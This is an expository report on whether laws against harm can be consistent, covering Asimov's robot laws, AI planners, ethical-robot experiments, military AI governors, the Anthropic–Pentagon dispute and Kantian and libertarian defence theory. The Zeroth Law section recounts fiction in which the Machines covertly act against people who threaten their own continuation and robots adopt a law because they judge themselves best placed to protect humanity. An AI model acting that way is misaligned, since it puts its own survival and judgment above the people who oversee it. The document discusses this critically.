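Even with the loophole closed, the robot would have to let A kill B. Anthropic accepts a similar drawback in its hard constraints for Claude, which impose no duty to prevent attacks.

### Ranking the duties or minimising total harm

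A lawgiver who wants robots to rescue people could keep both clauses and rank them. If the ban on injury comes first, a robot must prevent harm only when it can do so without injuring anyone, so it again lets B die. It must also refuse to cause small injuries that would prevent large ones. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie snatches a girl from the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. If that counts as an injury, this ranking would have forbidden the rescue.

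If the duty to prevent harm comes first, the robot breaks A's arm and saves B. But it must also injure an innocent bystander whenever that is the only way to save someone else.

Neither ranking helps when two duties to prevent harm conflict. If two people are drowning too far apart for a robot to save both, it will fail to prevent harm to one of them, even though it injures no one.

Alternatively, the lawgiver could replace both clauses with an instruction to minimise total harm, whether the robot would cause the harm or merely fail to prevent it. If hᵢ(a) is the harm that person i suffers when the robot does a, the robot must choose the act with the lowest value of

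H(a) = h₁(a) + h₂(a) + … + hₙ(a).

As long as the robot has a finite number of options, at least one has the lowest total harm. If the robot can't predict what others will do, it can compare expected totals instead. The robot can then always obey the law, but the law no longer bans harm and sometimes requires a robot to kill.

Asimov's robots often reason this way. In a passage quoted by Clarke, one explains that judging people's talent or usefulness to society would take too long, and concludes, "So we go by numbers." A character in a later novel says that harm done by acting generally outweighs harm done by failing to act, other things being roughly equal.

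The next table compares the repairs in four cases, on the assumption that all deaths count equally, a broken arm counts for less than a death, and the robot has no other way to save the victims.

| What the robot would have to do | Ban on injury first | Duty to prevent harm first | Least total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break one attacker's arm to save one victim's life | forbidden | required | required |
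| Kill one attacker to save one victim | forbidden | required | permitted but not required |
| Kill three attackers to save one victim | forbidden | required | forbidden |
| Kill one innocent person to save two others | forbidden | required | required |

Many people would want the robot to save the victim from three attackers, but not to kill an innocent person to save two others. None of the repairs gives both answers, because none takes account of who is responsible for the threat. Counting deaths favours the attackers if there are enough of them. Asimov's preference for passivity would spare the innocent person in the second case, but it would let the attackers kill the victim in the first.

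### The Zeroth Law

Asimov also tried a version of the law that protects humanity as a whole instead of individual people. In "The Evitable Conflict", computers called Machines manage the world economy. Calvin argues that because they work for everyone, their First Law forbids them to harm humanity or let it come to harm. The Machines expect their own destruction to damage the economy more than anything else would, so they quietly act against the people who threaten them.

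In 1985, Asimov set this out as a Zeroth Law that overrides the First. A robot could now harm one person if humanity would otherwise come to harm. Clarke reports several objections from Asimov's own fiction. A roboticist complains that humanity is an abstraction no one can point to, and a robot observes that the new law deals with "vague groups and probabilities". The robots adopt it anyway because they believe they are best placed to deal with these problems. Clarke thinks this would make them more likely to treat humans paternalistically.

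The Zeroth Law usually doesn't help the robot watching A and B, because the fate of humanity seldom depends on a fight between two people. When it doesn't, both clauses of the First Law still apply. When humanity is at stake, the same problem can arise on a larger scale, because the Zeroth Law has its own inaction clause. Suppose a robot could stop a devastating war only by shutting down the world's power supply. It would harm humanity if it acted and allow humanity to come to harm if it didn't. Robots on opposing sides of a war could also disagree about whose victory would be better for humanity, and each could claim that the law required it to fight.

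### Weld and Etzioni's planner

Computer scientists later treated the First Law as a design problem. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) studied planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. They worried about programs that carry out orders too literally. For example, a software agent told to free up disk space might delete files that no one could replace.

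Their planner represents harm as a change to some condition that people want to preserve. It does not measure people's welfare. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and W₁ to Wₙ the states after each of its n actions. A user can impose two kinds of constraint.

- *dont-disturb(C)*: if C is true in W₀, it must still be true after every action.
- *restore(C)*: if C is true in W₀, it must be true again in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

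A dont-disturb constraint forbids the agent to cause certain harms, even temporarily. A restore constraint lets it make a mess if it cleans up afterwards, as when it decompresses old mail files to search them and then compresses them again. The user's orders override restore constraints but not dont-disturb constraints. The agent may therefore leave a mess if it can't obey an order otherwise, but it must refuse any order that it can carry out only by violating a dont-disturb constraint.

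Suppose a dont-disturb constraint requires every file either to have a copy on tape or to remain on the disk. Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it checks each effect of the action against the constraint. If it finds a threat, it has four options:

- ignore the threat, if the harmful effect was already present at the start;
- make sure the effect won't occur, if it occurs only under certain conditions;
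- make the effect harmless, for instance by copying a file to tape before deleting it;
- drop the action and look for another.

Weld and Etzioni point out that any set of dont-disturb constraints is mutually consistent. An agent can protect both "the door is open" and "the door is shut" by leaving the door as it found it. Dont-disturb constraints only forbid changes, so an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Von Wright's two orders about the window caused endless work because each required a change.

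But this guarantee assumes that only the agent changes the world, which rules out adversaries. If A killed B while the agent was working, the agent would violate *dont-disturb(B is alive)* on a literal reading, even if it had nothing to do with B's death, because the definition compares states of the world regardless of who changed them. A lawgiver could restrict the constraint to changes the agent causes, but then the agent would have no duty to stop A.

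Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant if it prevents a human from harming herself. They consider adding the name of whoever is subject to a constraint, so that *dont-disturb(everyone, C)* would require the agent to try to stop anyone from making C false. They point out that the agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy away things people are still using. It might also neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. A law against harm raises a further difficulty, because an agent that must protect both A and B from everyone, itself included, may be able to save B only by injuring A. Doing nothing would then also violate a constraint, so the agent is again in a quandary.

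They also left open how to weigh one harm against another without heavy computation, how to limit the resources an agent uses up, and how an agent should act when its information is incomplete and the world is changing. Pynadath and Tambe's *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2002) responds directly to their call.

### An experiment with two robots and a hole

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, the Bristol robotics researchers Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested a duty to prevent harm on real machines. They put small wheeled robots in an arena measuring 220 by 180 centimetres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Only one robot, the rescuer, could detect the hole. The others stood in for humans and drove straight towards it.

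Every half second, a simulator called a consequence engine predicted the next ten seconds for each of about 30 actions the rescuer could take. If all the actions left the human equally safe, the rescuer chose one that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action that was least dangerous for the human. In the researchers' worked example, falling into the hole has a danger score of 10 and a low-speed collision has a 4, so the robot should bump into a person to keep her out of the hole. Winfield and colleagues compare this rule with the First Law, but it is closer to minimising harm, because it allows a small injury that prevents a larger one.

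The rescuer always avoided the hole when it was alone. With one proxy human in the arena, it saved the proxy in every run by driving towards it, which triggered the proxy's collision-avoidance system and made the proxy turn away. The researchers then added a second proxy, and both headed for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved at least one proxy about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. That works out at 3 runs in which it saved both, 16 in which it saved one and 14 in which it saved neither.

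Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, describes "really great dithering" in a run where the rescuer saved neither proxy. The proxies were in equal danger, so the consequence engine gave neither priority. The rescuer tried to reach both and was too late to save either. It did better in other runs because of noise. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one proxy first.

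The rule was consistent, since it allowed the rescuer to save either proxy, but the rescuer had no way to pick one and stick to its choice. Asimov imagined a similar failure in "Runaround", where a robot circles a source of danger because an order to approach it exactly balances the robot's drive to protect itself. Clarke suggests programming robots to recognise a deadlock and choose arbitrarily. Winfield and colleagues chose not to add such a rule because they thought it should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering convenience. A coin toss seems fair between two identical robots, but with real people someone would first have to decide whether differences such as age should count.

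The experiment shows that a simple machine can act on a duty to prevent harm, but it tests very little of what happens in a conflict. The proxies were not attacking each other, and the rescuer never had to injure one to save the other. The rescuer also depended on an external tracking system and a preprogrammed map of the arena.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given real robots moral principles, as most work had been theoretical or had used simulations. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield explains that a robot can use a simulator to estimate consequences, but that it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties. Researchers later developed a programming language intended to make consequence engines easier to verify. Researchers also built a robot assistant that predicted which button a person was about to press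 and waved its arms if she was reaching for the wrong one. She had no adversary, so the robot could help her without harming anyone else.

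## What follows if the law permits harming adversaries?

An army could not use a robot that obeyed the First Law, because the robot would protect the enemy as carefully as its own side. A lawgiver who wants agents to be able to fight has to permit some harm, and the obvious way is to add a licence to the ban, as in the numbered argument. Writing such a law in symbols shows which parts of it produce the contradiction. Let H(x, y) mean that x harms y, and Adv(x, y) that y is an adversary of x. As before, P means "permitted" and F means "forbidden".

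1. The ban: for any two different agents x and y, F(H(x, y)).
2. The licence: for any x and y, if Adv(x, y), then P(H(x, y)).
3. The facts: Adv(a, b).
4. From 1, F(H(a, b)), which by definition means not-P(H(a, b)).
5. From 2 and 3, P(H(a, b)).
6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other.

The ban on harm and the licence to harm adversaries don't contradict each other by themselves, but together they imply that no one has an adversary. A drafter who tests the law on a peaceful population will therefore find nothing wrong, and the contradiction will appear when two agents become adversaries. The standard of formal consistency reveals the fault earlier because it covers every possible case.

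Line 4 treats permission as the absence of a prohibition. On von Wright's view of express permission, the derivation needs the extra premise that the law never forbids what it expressly permits. Without this premise, the two clauses clash but don't logically contradict each other.

### Reading the licence as an exception

The contradiction disappears if the lawgiver narrows the ban:

for any two different agents x and y, if not-Adv(x, y), then F(H(x, y)).

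This ban does not cover a's attack on b. The licence can stay, because it now covers exactly the pairs that the ban leaves out. Every agent can also always obey the law, since an agent that attacks no one still breaks no rule.

The lawgiver could also narrow the ban and delete the licence. Harm to adversaries would then be permitted only in von Wright's weak sense, because the law would neither forbid it nor expressly allow it. The difference matters if the lawgiver later adds another rule, such as a ban on poison. Without the licence, the new ban protects adversaries too. If the law expressly lets agents harm adversaries by any means, the new ban clashes with the licence, and someone has to write a second exception. An express permission can also limit lower authorities. A town council, which can usually forbid what parliament has never mentioned, may have no power to forbid what parliament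 has expressly allowed.

Lawyers often reach the same result without redrafting the law. Under the maxim *lex specialis derogat legi generali*, a specific provision prevails over a general one. The licence is more specific because it covers only adversaries, while the ban covers everyone. If the ban prevailed, the licence would never apply. Judges assume that a lawgiver doesn't write clauses with no effect, so they read the licence as an exception.

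In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that human rights law still forbids states to take life arbitrarily in war. But it said the law of armed conflict, as the more specific law, determines which killings in war are arbitrary.

The maxim fails when neither rule is narrower than the other. "Harm no child" and "you may harm your adversaries" overlap in the case of a child soldier, but each also covers cases that the other doesn't. Lawyers can ask whether one rule comes from a higher authority or a later date, but neither test helps if the same parliament passed both rules on the same day. The maxim also doesn't apply when the lawgiver has ruled out exceptions. The UN Convention against Torture provides that not even a state of war can justify torture, so a general permission to harm enemies doesn't permit torturing them.

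### What the exception costs

Permitting harm to adversaries makes the law consistent but leaves agents unprotected from their adversaries. Ten agents form 90 ordered pairs, since each could harm any of the other nine. A ban on all harm protects the potential victim in all 90. If the agents split into two camps of five, and everyone in one camp is an adversary of everyone in the other, a ban that exempts harm to adversaries applies only within the camps. Each camp contains 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, so the potential victim is protected in 40 pairs and unprotected in the other 50.

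| How the ten agents are divided | Pairs in which the law protects the victim |
|---|---|
| No one has an adversary | 90 |
| Nine agents against one outcast | 72 |
| Two camps of five | 40 |
| Five camps of two | 10 |
| Everyone against everyone | 0 |

In the last row, the law is consistent but forbids nothing. In the second row, the law still protects four fifths of the pairs, but the outcast has lost all protection, while each of the others has lost it only against the outcast. Totals also understate the loss, because people are in most danger from those who would gain by harming them, and the exception removes the ban in just those cases.

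### Who decides who is an adversary?

How many pairs of agents the law still protects depends on who counts as an adversary. The definition used so far depends only on how sharply the agents' aims conflict, so a mugger and a passer-by are adversaries because both want the money in the passer-by's wallet. A law that permitted harming adversaries in this sense would permit the mugging.

If each agent may decide for itself who its adversaries are, A can remove B's protection by declaring B an adversary. In practice, the law then protects B from A only if A has chosen to leave B alone. If B doesn't declare A an adversary in return, A may attack B but B may not attack A.

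An official list avoids both problems, but whoever compiles it decides whom the law protects. The National Interest's *The Third Offset Must Update Asimov's Laws of Robotics* describes the "disposition matrix", a list of terrorism suspects that Obama administration officials used to choose targets for armed drones. The article calls "deciding who gets to decide" the ethical challenge of military robotics. The officials who compiled this list belonged to one side of the conflict. If a single law binds both sides and lets each keep its own list, each can again remove the other's protection at will.

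Drafters might permit "aggression" against adversaries. Biologists use the word for fighting of any kind, and in that sense the clause simply permits fighting. But in law and ethics, aggression usually means a wrongful attack. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition, for example, no political, economic or military consideration can justify aggression. Permitting aggression in this sense is contradictory, because it permits what the law counts as wrong.

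A clause permitting aggression against adversaries permits nothing, even if it is read as an exception. Aggression means wrongful attack, and if the law no longer counts attacks on adversaries as wrongful, they are not aggression. A drafter who wants to allow certain attacks must describe attacks in neutral terms and then say which are lawful.

### Polemarchus and Socrates

Plato examined a rule of this kind in Book I of the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC. Polemarchus starts from the poet Simonides' saying that it is just to give people what they are owed. He thinks friends are owed help and enemies are owed harm, so justice requires both. This rule makes harming enemies a duty, not just a permission, but it is still consistent because Polemarchus has not also banned harm.

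Socrates therefore needs a second principle that the rule will clash with, and he draws one out of Polemarchus in steps.

1. People treat those they believe to be good as friends, and those they believe to be bad as enemies.
2. They sometimes make mistakes, so some of their enemies are good.
3. Good people are just and do no wrong.
4. So Polemarchus's rule sometimes makes it just to harm people who do no wrong.

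Polemarchus can't accept this, and he agrees that it is just to harm the unjust and to help the just. He now holds two rules that conflict for anyone with an enemy who is just. One rule requires harming this enemy, and the other requires helping him.

Polemarchus avoids the contradiction by redefining "friend" and "enemy". A friend is now someone who both seems and is good, and an enemy is someone who both seems and is bad. A good person who seems bad is neither, so the rule no longer applies where it clashed with the other principle.

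The argument from mistakes succeeds against a rule based on what people believe, but only because Polemarchus cares whether his victims deserve harm. Someone who put loyalty above merit could have kept the original rule. Under his revised definition of an enemy, a person can't tell her real enemies from good people who merely seem bad to her, so she can't be sure when the rule applies. If the rule only permitted harm, she could avoid mistakes by harming no one, but Polemarchus makes harming enemies a duty. The new definition also has little to do with conflict, since two decent soldiers on opposite sides are not enemies under it and two criminals in the same gang might be.

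Socrates then attacks the repaired rule with an argument about harm. Harming a horse makes it a worse horse, and harming people makes them worse human beings. Justice is part of what makes human beings good, so harming people makes them less just. But just people can't use justice to make others unjust, any more than musicians can use music to make people unmusical. So a just person never harms anyone, friend or enemy.

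If this argument is sound, no licence to harm adversaries can be just, and only the plain ban is left. But the argument depends on an unusual meaning of harm, since a man who loses his land or breaks his arm is worse off without necessarily becoming less just. If harm means only moral damage, the ban still allows a just person to kill enemies as long as she doesn't corrupt them.

The comparison with music is also doubtful. Socrates argued earlier that whoever is best at guarding against a disease is also best at producing it unnoticed, so by his own account a skill can serve opposite ends. A defender of Socrates could reply that justice is different because it includes a good aim as well as a skill. But Polemarchus thinks justice aims only at the good of friends, so the defender would have to show that it aims at everyone's. Plato also keeps the distinction between friends and enemies in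 Book II, where Socrates wants the guardians of his ideal city to be like well-bred dogs, gentle with their own people and fierce with enemies.

### Putting "friend" for "human"

Changing one word could build the same distinction into Asimov's laws. The First Law would then forbid a robot to injure a friend or, through inaction, to let a friend come to harm. An article in The National Interest predicts that the US military will make this change "by default" and that commanders will have screens on which friends glow blue and enemies red.

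The change resolves some of the cases in which a robot sees A attack B and can stop A only by injuring him.

| A, the attacker | B, the victim | What the rewritten law requires |
|---|---|---|
| enemy | friend | The robot must save B, even by injuring A |
| friend | friend | Injuring A and letting B come to harm are both forbidden |
| friend | enemy | The robot must not injure A and need not save B |
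| enemy | enemy | Nothing |

The original dilemma remains when the attacker and the victim are both friends. If only the victim is a friend, the law doesn't limit how much force a robot can use. The robot would have to kill any number of enemies if that were the only way to save one friend from a broken finger.

A law that forbids only harming friends also gives no protection to people who are neither friends nor enemies. Suppose the ten agents form two camps of four, with two neutral agents who have no friends. A law against harming anyone except adversaries protects 58 of the 90 pairs, while a law against harming friends protects only the 24 pairs inside the camps. In war, most of the people who lose protection this way would be civilians.

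According to the article, an enemy could also hack the machines or recruit them for its own side. A robot that has changed sides may attack its former owners while still following the same rule. If the Second Law still requires robots to obey human beings, an enemy soldier could order the robot to leave, and it would have to go unless a friend would come to harm as a result.

### Arkin's ethical governor

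The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a more discriminating design in *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007), with funding from the US Army. His "ethical governor" is a component that checks any lethal action that the robot's other software proposes and blocks it if it is not permitted. The constraints come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement for the mission. Some forbid an attack and others oblige the robot to make one. In simplified form,

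permitted lethal acts = {acts that no constraint forbids and at least one constraint requires}.

The robot may fire only if it meets all of these conditions:

- someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and military necessity exists;
- the robot has identified the target with enough certainty;
- no constraint forbids the attack;
- at least one constraint requires it.

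The robot must then choose its weapon and method so as to keep the damage to civilians proportionate.

This law can't both permit and forbid the same attack, because the permitted set excludes any attack that a constraint forbids. The robot holds its fire if one constraint requires an attack and another forbids it, or if no constraint applies. Ordinary law, by contrast, usually permits what it doesn't forbid. In one of Arkin's examples, from 2006, American forces in Afghanistan did not fire on a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral, because the rules of engagement protected cemeteries. The governor would block the attack because the fighters, though legitimate targets, were in a forbidden place.

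A robot can always obey the governor by holding its fire. This is the null-action proof again, and again anyone the attack would have saved goes unprotected. Arkin's category of enemy is also less rigid than a colour on a screen, because the robot may not attack fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

The governor's guarantee holds only if the robot has classified its target correctly. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has objected that robots lack the sensors and the understanding to tell fighters from civilians. If a robot mistakes a farmer's spade for a rifle, the governor may approve an attack that the laws of war forbid. Socrates' point that people can be wrong about who their enemies are therefore applies to machines too, and a consistent set of rules does not correct the mistake.

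### Developers' limits on military use

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can set their own limits. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Google still offered to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The pledge made no exception for enemies because it ruled out types of product, regardless of whom they would injure. In February 2025 Google dropped the list, and two of its executives argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

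Anthropic never refused to help the United States fight. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive supports using AI to defeat "autocratic adversaries". "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the defence department. Anthropic's models also don't all follow the same rules. The company wrote Claude's constitution for its general-access models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

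According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. By January 2026 its contract terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department had asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

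So both sides accepted that Claude could be used against adversaries. One of the remaining limits protected a class of people, Americans but not foreigners, and the other restricted a method of fighting, whoever the victims were. The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. Under "all lawful uses", American law alone would have set them, and in practice the department would usually have been the first to interpret that law. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

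On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge, Rita Lin, later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because the second would have meant that the company was essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department then designated it a supply chain risk under two different statutes. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the military nevertheless kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

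Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

| Statute | Court | Ruling in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title 10 of the US Code, section 3252 | Federal district court in San Francisco | 27 August: designation unlawful |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Federal appeals court in Washington | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on all business between defence contractors and Anthropic. Her order left the department free to choose another supplier.

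The appeals court saw the model's restrictions as the risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the majority's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. A refusal that follows the model's rules can still endanger soldiers who rely on the model. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

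The courts also weighed Anthropic's control over the software differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't access Claude once the department has installed it, and that the usage limits are only contractual. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates that change its behaviour.

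The rulings don't formally contradict each other, because they concern designations under different statutes. Lin removed one prohibition but gave contractors no express permission that could override the other. The government "only had to win once", as the law firm puts it, so contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department. They may still use it for other customers, which is also how Amodei interpreted the designation letter in March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

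The case was still open in late November 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision in San Francisco.

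Meanwhile the department has been replacing Claude. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a television interview of 20 November in which Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said that the department no longer uses Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that go well beyond the two limits in the court record.

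## Does an exception for defence remove the contradiction?

Most legal systems forbid harm but allow force against an aggressor, someone who is committing a wrongful attack. People lose protection under this exception because of what they do, whereas a law that permits harming adversaries removes it because of who they are. A can't cancel B's protection by calling B an enemy, because B keeps it until B attacks someone wrongfully. The exception also resolves the case of the robot that watched A try to kill B. The robot may break A's arm, because A is the aggressor, but it may not injure an innocent bystander to save B.

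As with adversaries, the lawgiver has to build the exception into the ban, which then forbids harming only people who are not committing aggression. Whether this law is consistent depends on whether "aggression" has a consistent meaning.

### Hindering a hindrance to freedom

*Kant's Philosophy of Law*, a translation of his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), argues that a right includes the authority to enforce it. The argument starts from the principle that an act is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, one that binds everybody in the same way. It then has five steps.

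1. An act is wrong if it hinders the freedom that people have under a universal law.
2. Coercion hinders freedom.
3. Whatever resists a hindrance to something promotes that thing.
4. So coercion that resists a wrong promotes freedom under a universal law.
5. Such coercion is therefore consistent with everyone's freedom, and so it is right.

Kant concluded that, by the principle of contradiction, every right carries an authorisation to coerce anyone who violates it. He applied this to debts as well as physical attacks, so a creditor's right to payment means that the creditor may have the debtor forced to pay, whatever the debtor thinks of her duty.

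*Legal Coercion as a Moral Problem?* (Brecher and Hirsch, 2025) gives an example in which A tries to hit B, and B pushes A's arm away. The push wronged A only if A had a right to finish the blow, and A had no such right because the blow was wrong. Saying that both the blow and the push were wrong therefore implies a contradiction, that A both had and lacked a right to hit B. Accepting this reasoning means denying step 1 of the numbered argument at the start. The law never forbade B's push, because it forbids only interference with freedom that people are entitled to.

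The argument justifies only the force B needs to stop the wrong. A has no right to hit B, but A may still have a right not to have his arm broken. If B could have pushed the arm aside and broke it instead, the extra injury was not needed to stop the blow. But the argument sets no limit on how much harm B may do when nothing milder would work, and Kant seems to have accepted this. He wrote that a person may kill someone who wrongfully attacks her life, and that advice to show moderation belongs to ethics and not to right.

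In another respect, the argument justifies more force than Kant wanted. He thought that suicide violates a duty to oneself, and that other people may not enforce such duties. But if a man has no right to kill himself, a passer-by who grabs his arm to stop him does not wrong him. Brecher and Hirsch accept this result. A defender of the argument who wants to avoid it would have to add a premise, such as that people may use coercion only to protect someone else from the person they coerce.

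Some scholars doubt that the authority to coerce follows from the rest of Kant's theory. In *Why the Doctrine of Right does not belong in the Metaphysics*, Willaschek argues that right is not part of morality as defined by the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle. Ripstein (2009) explains in *Force and Freedom* that Kant himself held that people cannot enforce acquired rights, such as property, before they have public institutions to judge disputes.

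### Forfeiting the right not to be harmed

Defence can also be justified by forfeiture. Normally A has a claim not to be harmed, so B has a duty not to harm A. On the forfeiture view, A loses this claim by attacking B unjustly, and B then has a liberty to harm A. The ban on harm is consistent with B's defence because it protects only people who still have the claim. A still has a duty not to harm B, so A may not hit back when B defends himself.

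The loss must have limits. If A lost the claim completely, anyone could kill him for any reason, even years later. Supporters therefore usually say that A loses only his protection against the harm needed to stop this attack, and only while the attack lasts. The attack must also be unjust, because if every attack caused forfeiture, B would lose his own protection by resisting A, and the law would protect neither from the other.

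Hereth (2019), in *The Resurrection of Radical Pacifism*, distinguishes two ways a pacifist could reject killing in defence. One is to deny that attackers lose their right not to be harmed. The other is to accept that they lose it but deny that this is enough to make killing them permissible. Hereth compares the second position to the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman's view that people who commit serious crimes may deserve execution even though it is wrong to execute them.

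The second position is coherent because an attacker's loss of his claim removes only one objection to harming him. The law may also forbid using poison, for example, and that rule still applies after the claim is lost. Forfeiture therefore explains why B's defence need not wrong A, but it doesn't prove that the law permits everything B might do.

### Banning only the first use of force

Many libertarians base their politics on the non-aggression principle, which forbids people to initiate force but not to use it in defence. The economist Murray Rothbard wrote in 1963 that people may use violence only against someone who commits violence. The principle needs no exception for defence because it forbids only the initiation of force.

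Libertarians also count theft and trespass as aggression, even if the offender touches nobody. Suppose A walks across a field and B pushes him off it. If B owns the field, A was the aggressor and B defended his property. If everyone has a right to cross the field, B was the aggressor. The principle can't settle the dispute until someone has decided who has which rights over the field. The philosopher Jason Brennan makes this objection in general terms, arguing that libertarians and their critics agree that aggression is wrong but disagree about what counts as aggression, or who has a right to what.

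People who accept the same ban on aggression can also disagree about who the aggressor is, because they disagree about who has rights. Hereth discusses the argument that if pigs and cows have a right not to be unjustly harmed, people may kill farmers to defend them. Someone who thinks animals have no such right will call the farmer's killer the aggressor. Hereth thinks the best way to avoid permitting attacks on farmers is to reject defensive killing altogether, but one could also deny that animals have rights strong enough to justify killing in their defence.

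Valentini's *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom* finds a similar circle in Ripstein's version of the argument from freedom. Ripstein derives all rights from a right to be independent of other people's choices. People are independent if no one else decides what purposes their means will serve. But "their means" must refer to the means they have a right to, since otherwise the police would violate a thief's independence by stopping him from using what he had stolen. So the definition of freedom already relies on the rights that the theory is meant to derive from it.

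One of Ripstein's examples shows how much the definition assumes. Sam opens a shop next to John's and takes his customers by charging less. Ripstein thinks Sam leaves John worse off without wronging him. Valentini replies that this is true only if free competition gives people a right to whatever they gain by it. Some theories of justice reject such a right, at least when competition produces extreme inequality.

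Leaving rights out of the definition causes a different problem. If freedom means using whatever one happens to possess for any purpose one has, people's purposes will conflict, so, as Valentini points out, they can't all have this freedom without hindrance. In this report's terms, such freedoms are not jointly exercisable. A purely physical definition of aggression has similar drawbacks. If the aggressor is whoever touches the other person first, a woman who grabs a pickpocket to get her purse back may be the aggressor.

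Libertarians can answer the charge of circularity by defining rights before they define aggression. Rothbard held that people own themselves and any unowned resources they are the first to use. On that account, who owns the field does not depend on who the aggressor is, so the reasoning is not circular. But the verdict then depends on this theory of ownership, and someone who rejects the theory has no reason to accept the verdict.

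A Kantian could reply instead that freedom and rights belong to a single system and that neither comes first. Ripstein describes independence as an entitlement within a system of "reciprocal limits on freedom". Valentini thinks the phrase suggests a better theory, in which one principle defines freedom and another determines how much of it each person should have.

The source of the rights doesn't matter for consistency, as long as the law settles them before anyone applies the ban. Even then, the definition of a wrongful attack can be circular, because whether one attack is wrongful may depend on whether another is.

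### Rings of attackers

Suppose everyone agrees about who owns what and who has which rights. A simple law with a defence exception could then contain the following definition:

An attack is wrongful exactly when its target is not itself committing a wrongful attack.

In easy cases, this gives the expected answers. If A attacks B and B attacks no one, A's attack is wrongful. If C then attacks A to protect B, C's attack is lawful.

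Now suppose that A and B attack each other. Let a mean that A's attack is wrongful, and b that B's attack is wrongful. The definition requires

a = not-b and b = not-a.

| A's attack | B's attack | Does this fit the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| wrongful | wrongful | no, since each target is committing a wrongful attack |
| wrongful | lawful | yes |
| lawful | wrongful | yes |
| lawful | lawful | no, since neither target is committing a wrongful attack |

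A and B can each say that the other is the aggressor. Either verdict is consistent, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one, so a judge could agree with A or with B without misapplying the law.

With three attackers, the result is worse. A attacks B to protect C, B attacks C to protect A, and C attacks A to protect B. If c means that C's attack is wrongful, the definition requires

a = not-b, b = not-c and c = not-a.

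If A's attack is wrongful, then B's is lawful, so C's is wrongful, so A's is lawful. If A's attack is lawful, then B's is wrongful, so C's is lawful, so A's is wrongful. The next table checks all eight combinations, with W for wrongful and L for lawful.

| A's attack | B's attack | C's attack | Verdicts that violate the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | W | W | all three |
| W | W | L | A's |
| W | L | W | C's |
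| W | L | L | B's |
| L | W | W | B's |
| L | W | L | C's |
| L | L | W | A's |
| L | L | L | all three |

Every row contains at least one violation, so no consistent verdict exists and the law is formally inconsistent, even though it has no separate clause that permits attacks. Agents can still always obey it, because no one has to attack.

If each agent in a ring attacks the next, there are two consistent verdicts when the number of agents is even and none when it is odd. The liar paradox has the same structure. If three people stand in a ring and each says only that the next is lying, there is no consistent way to decide who is telling the truth.

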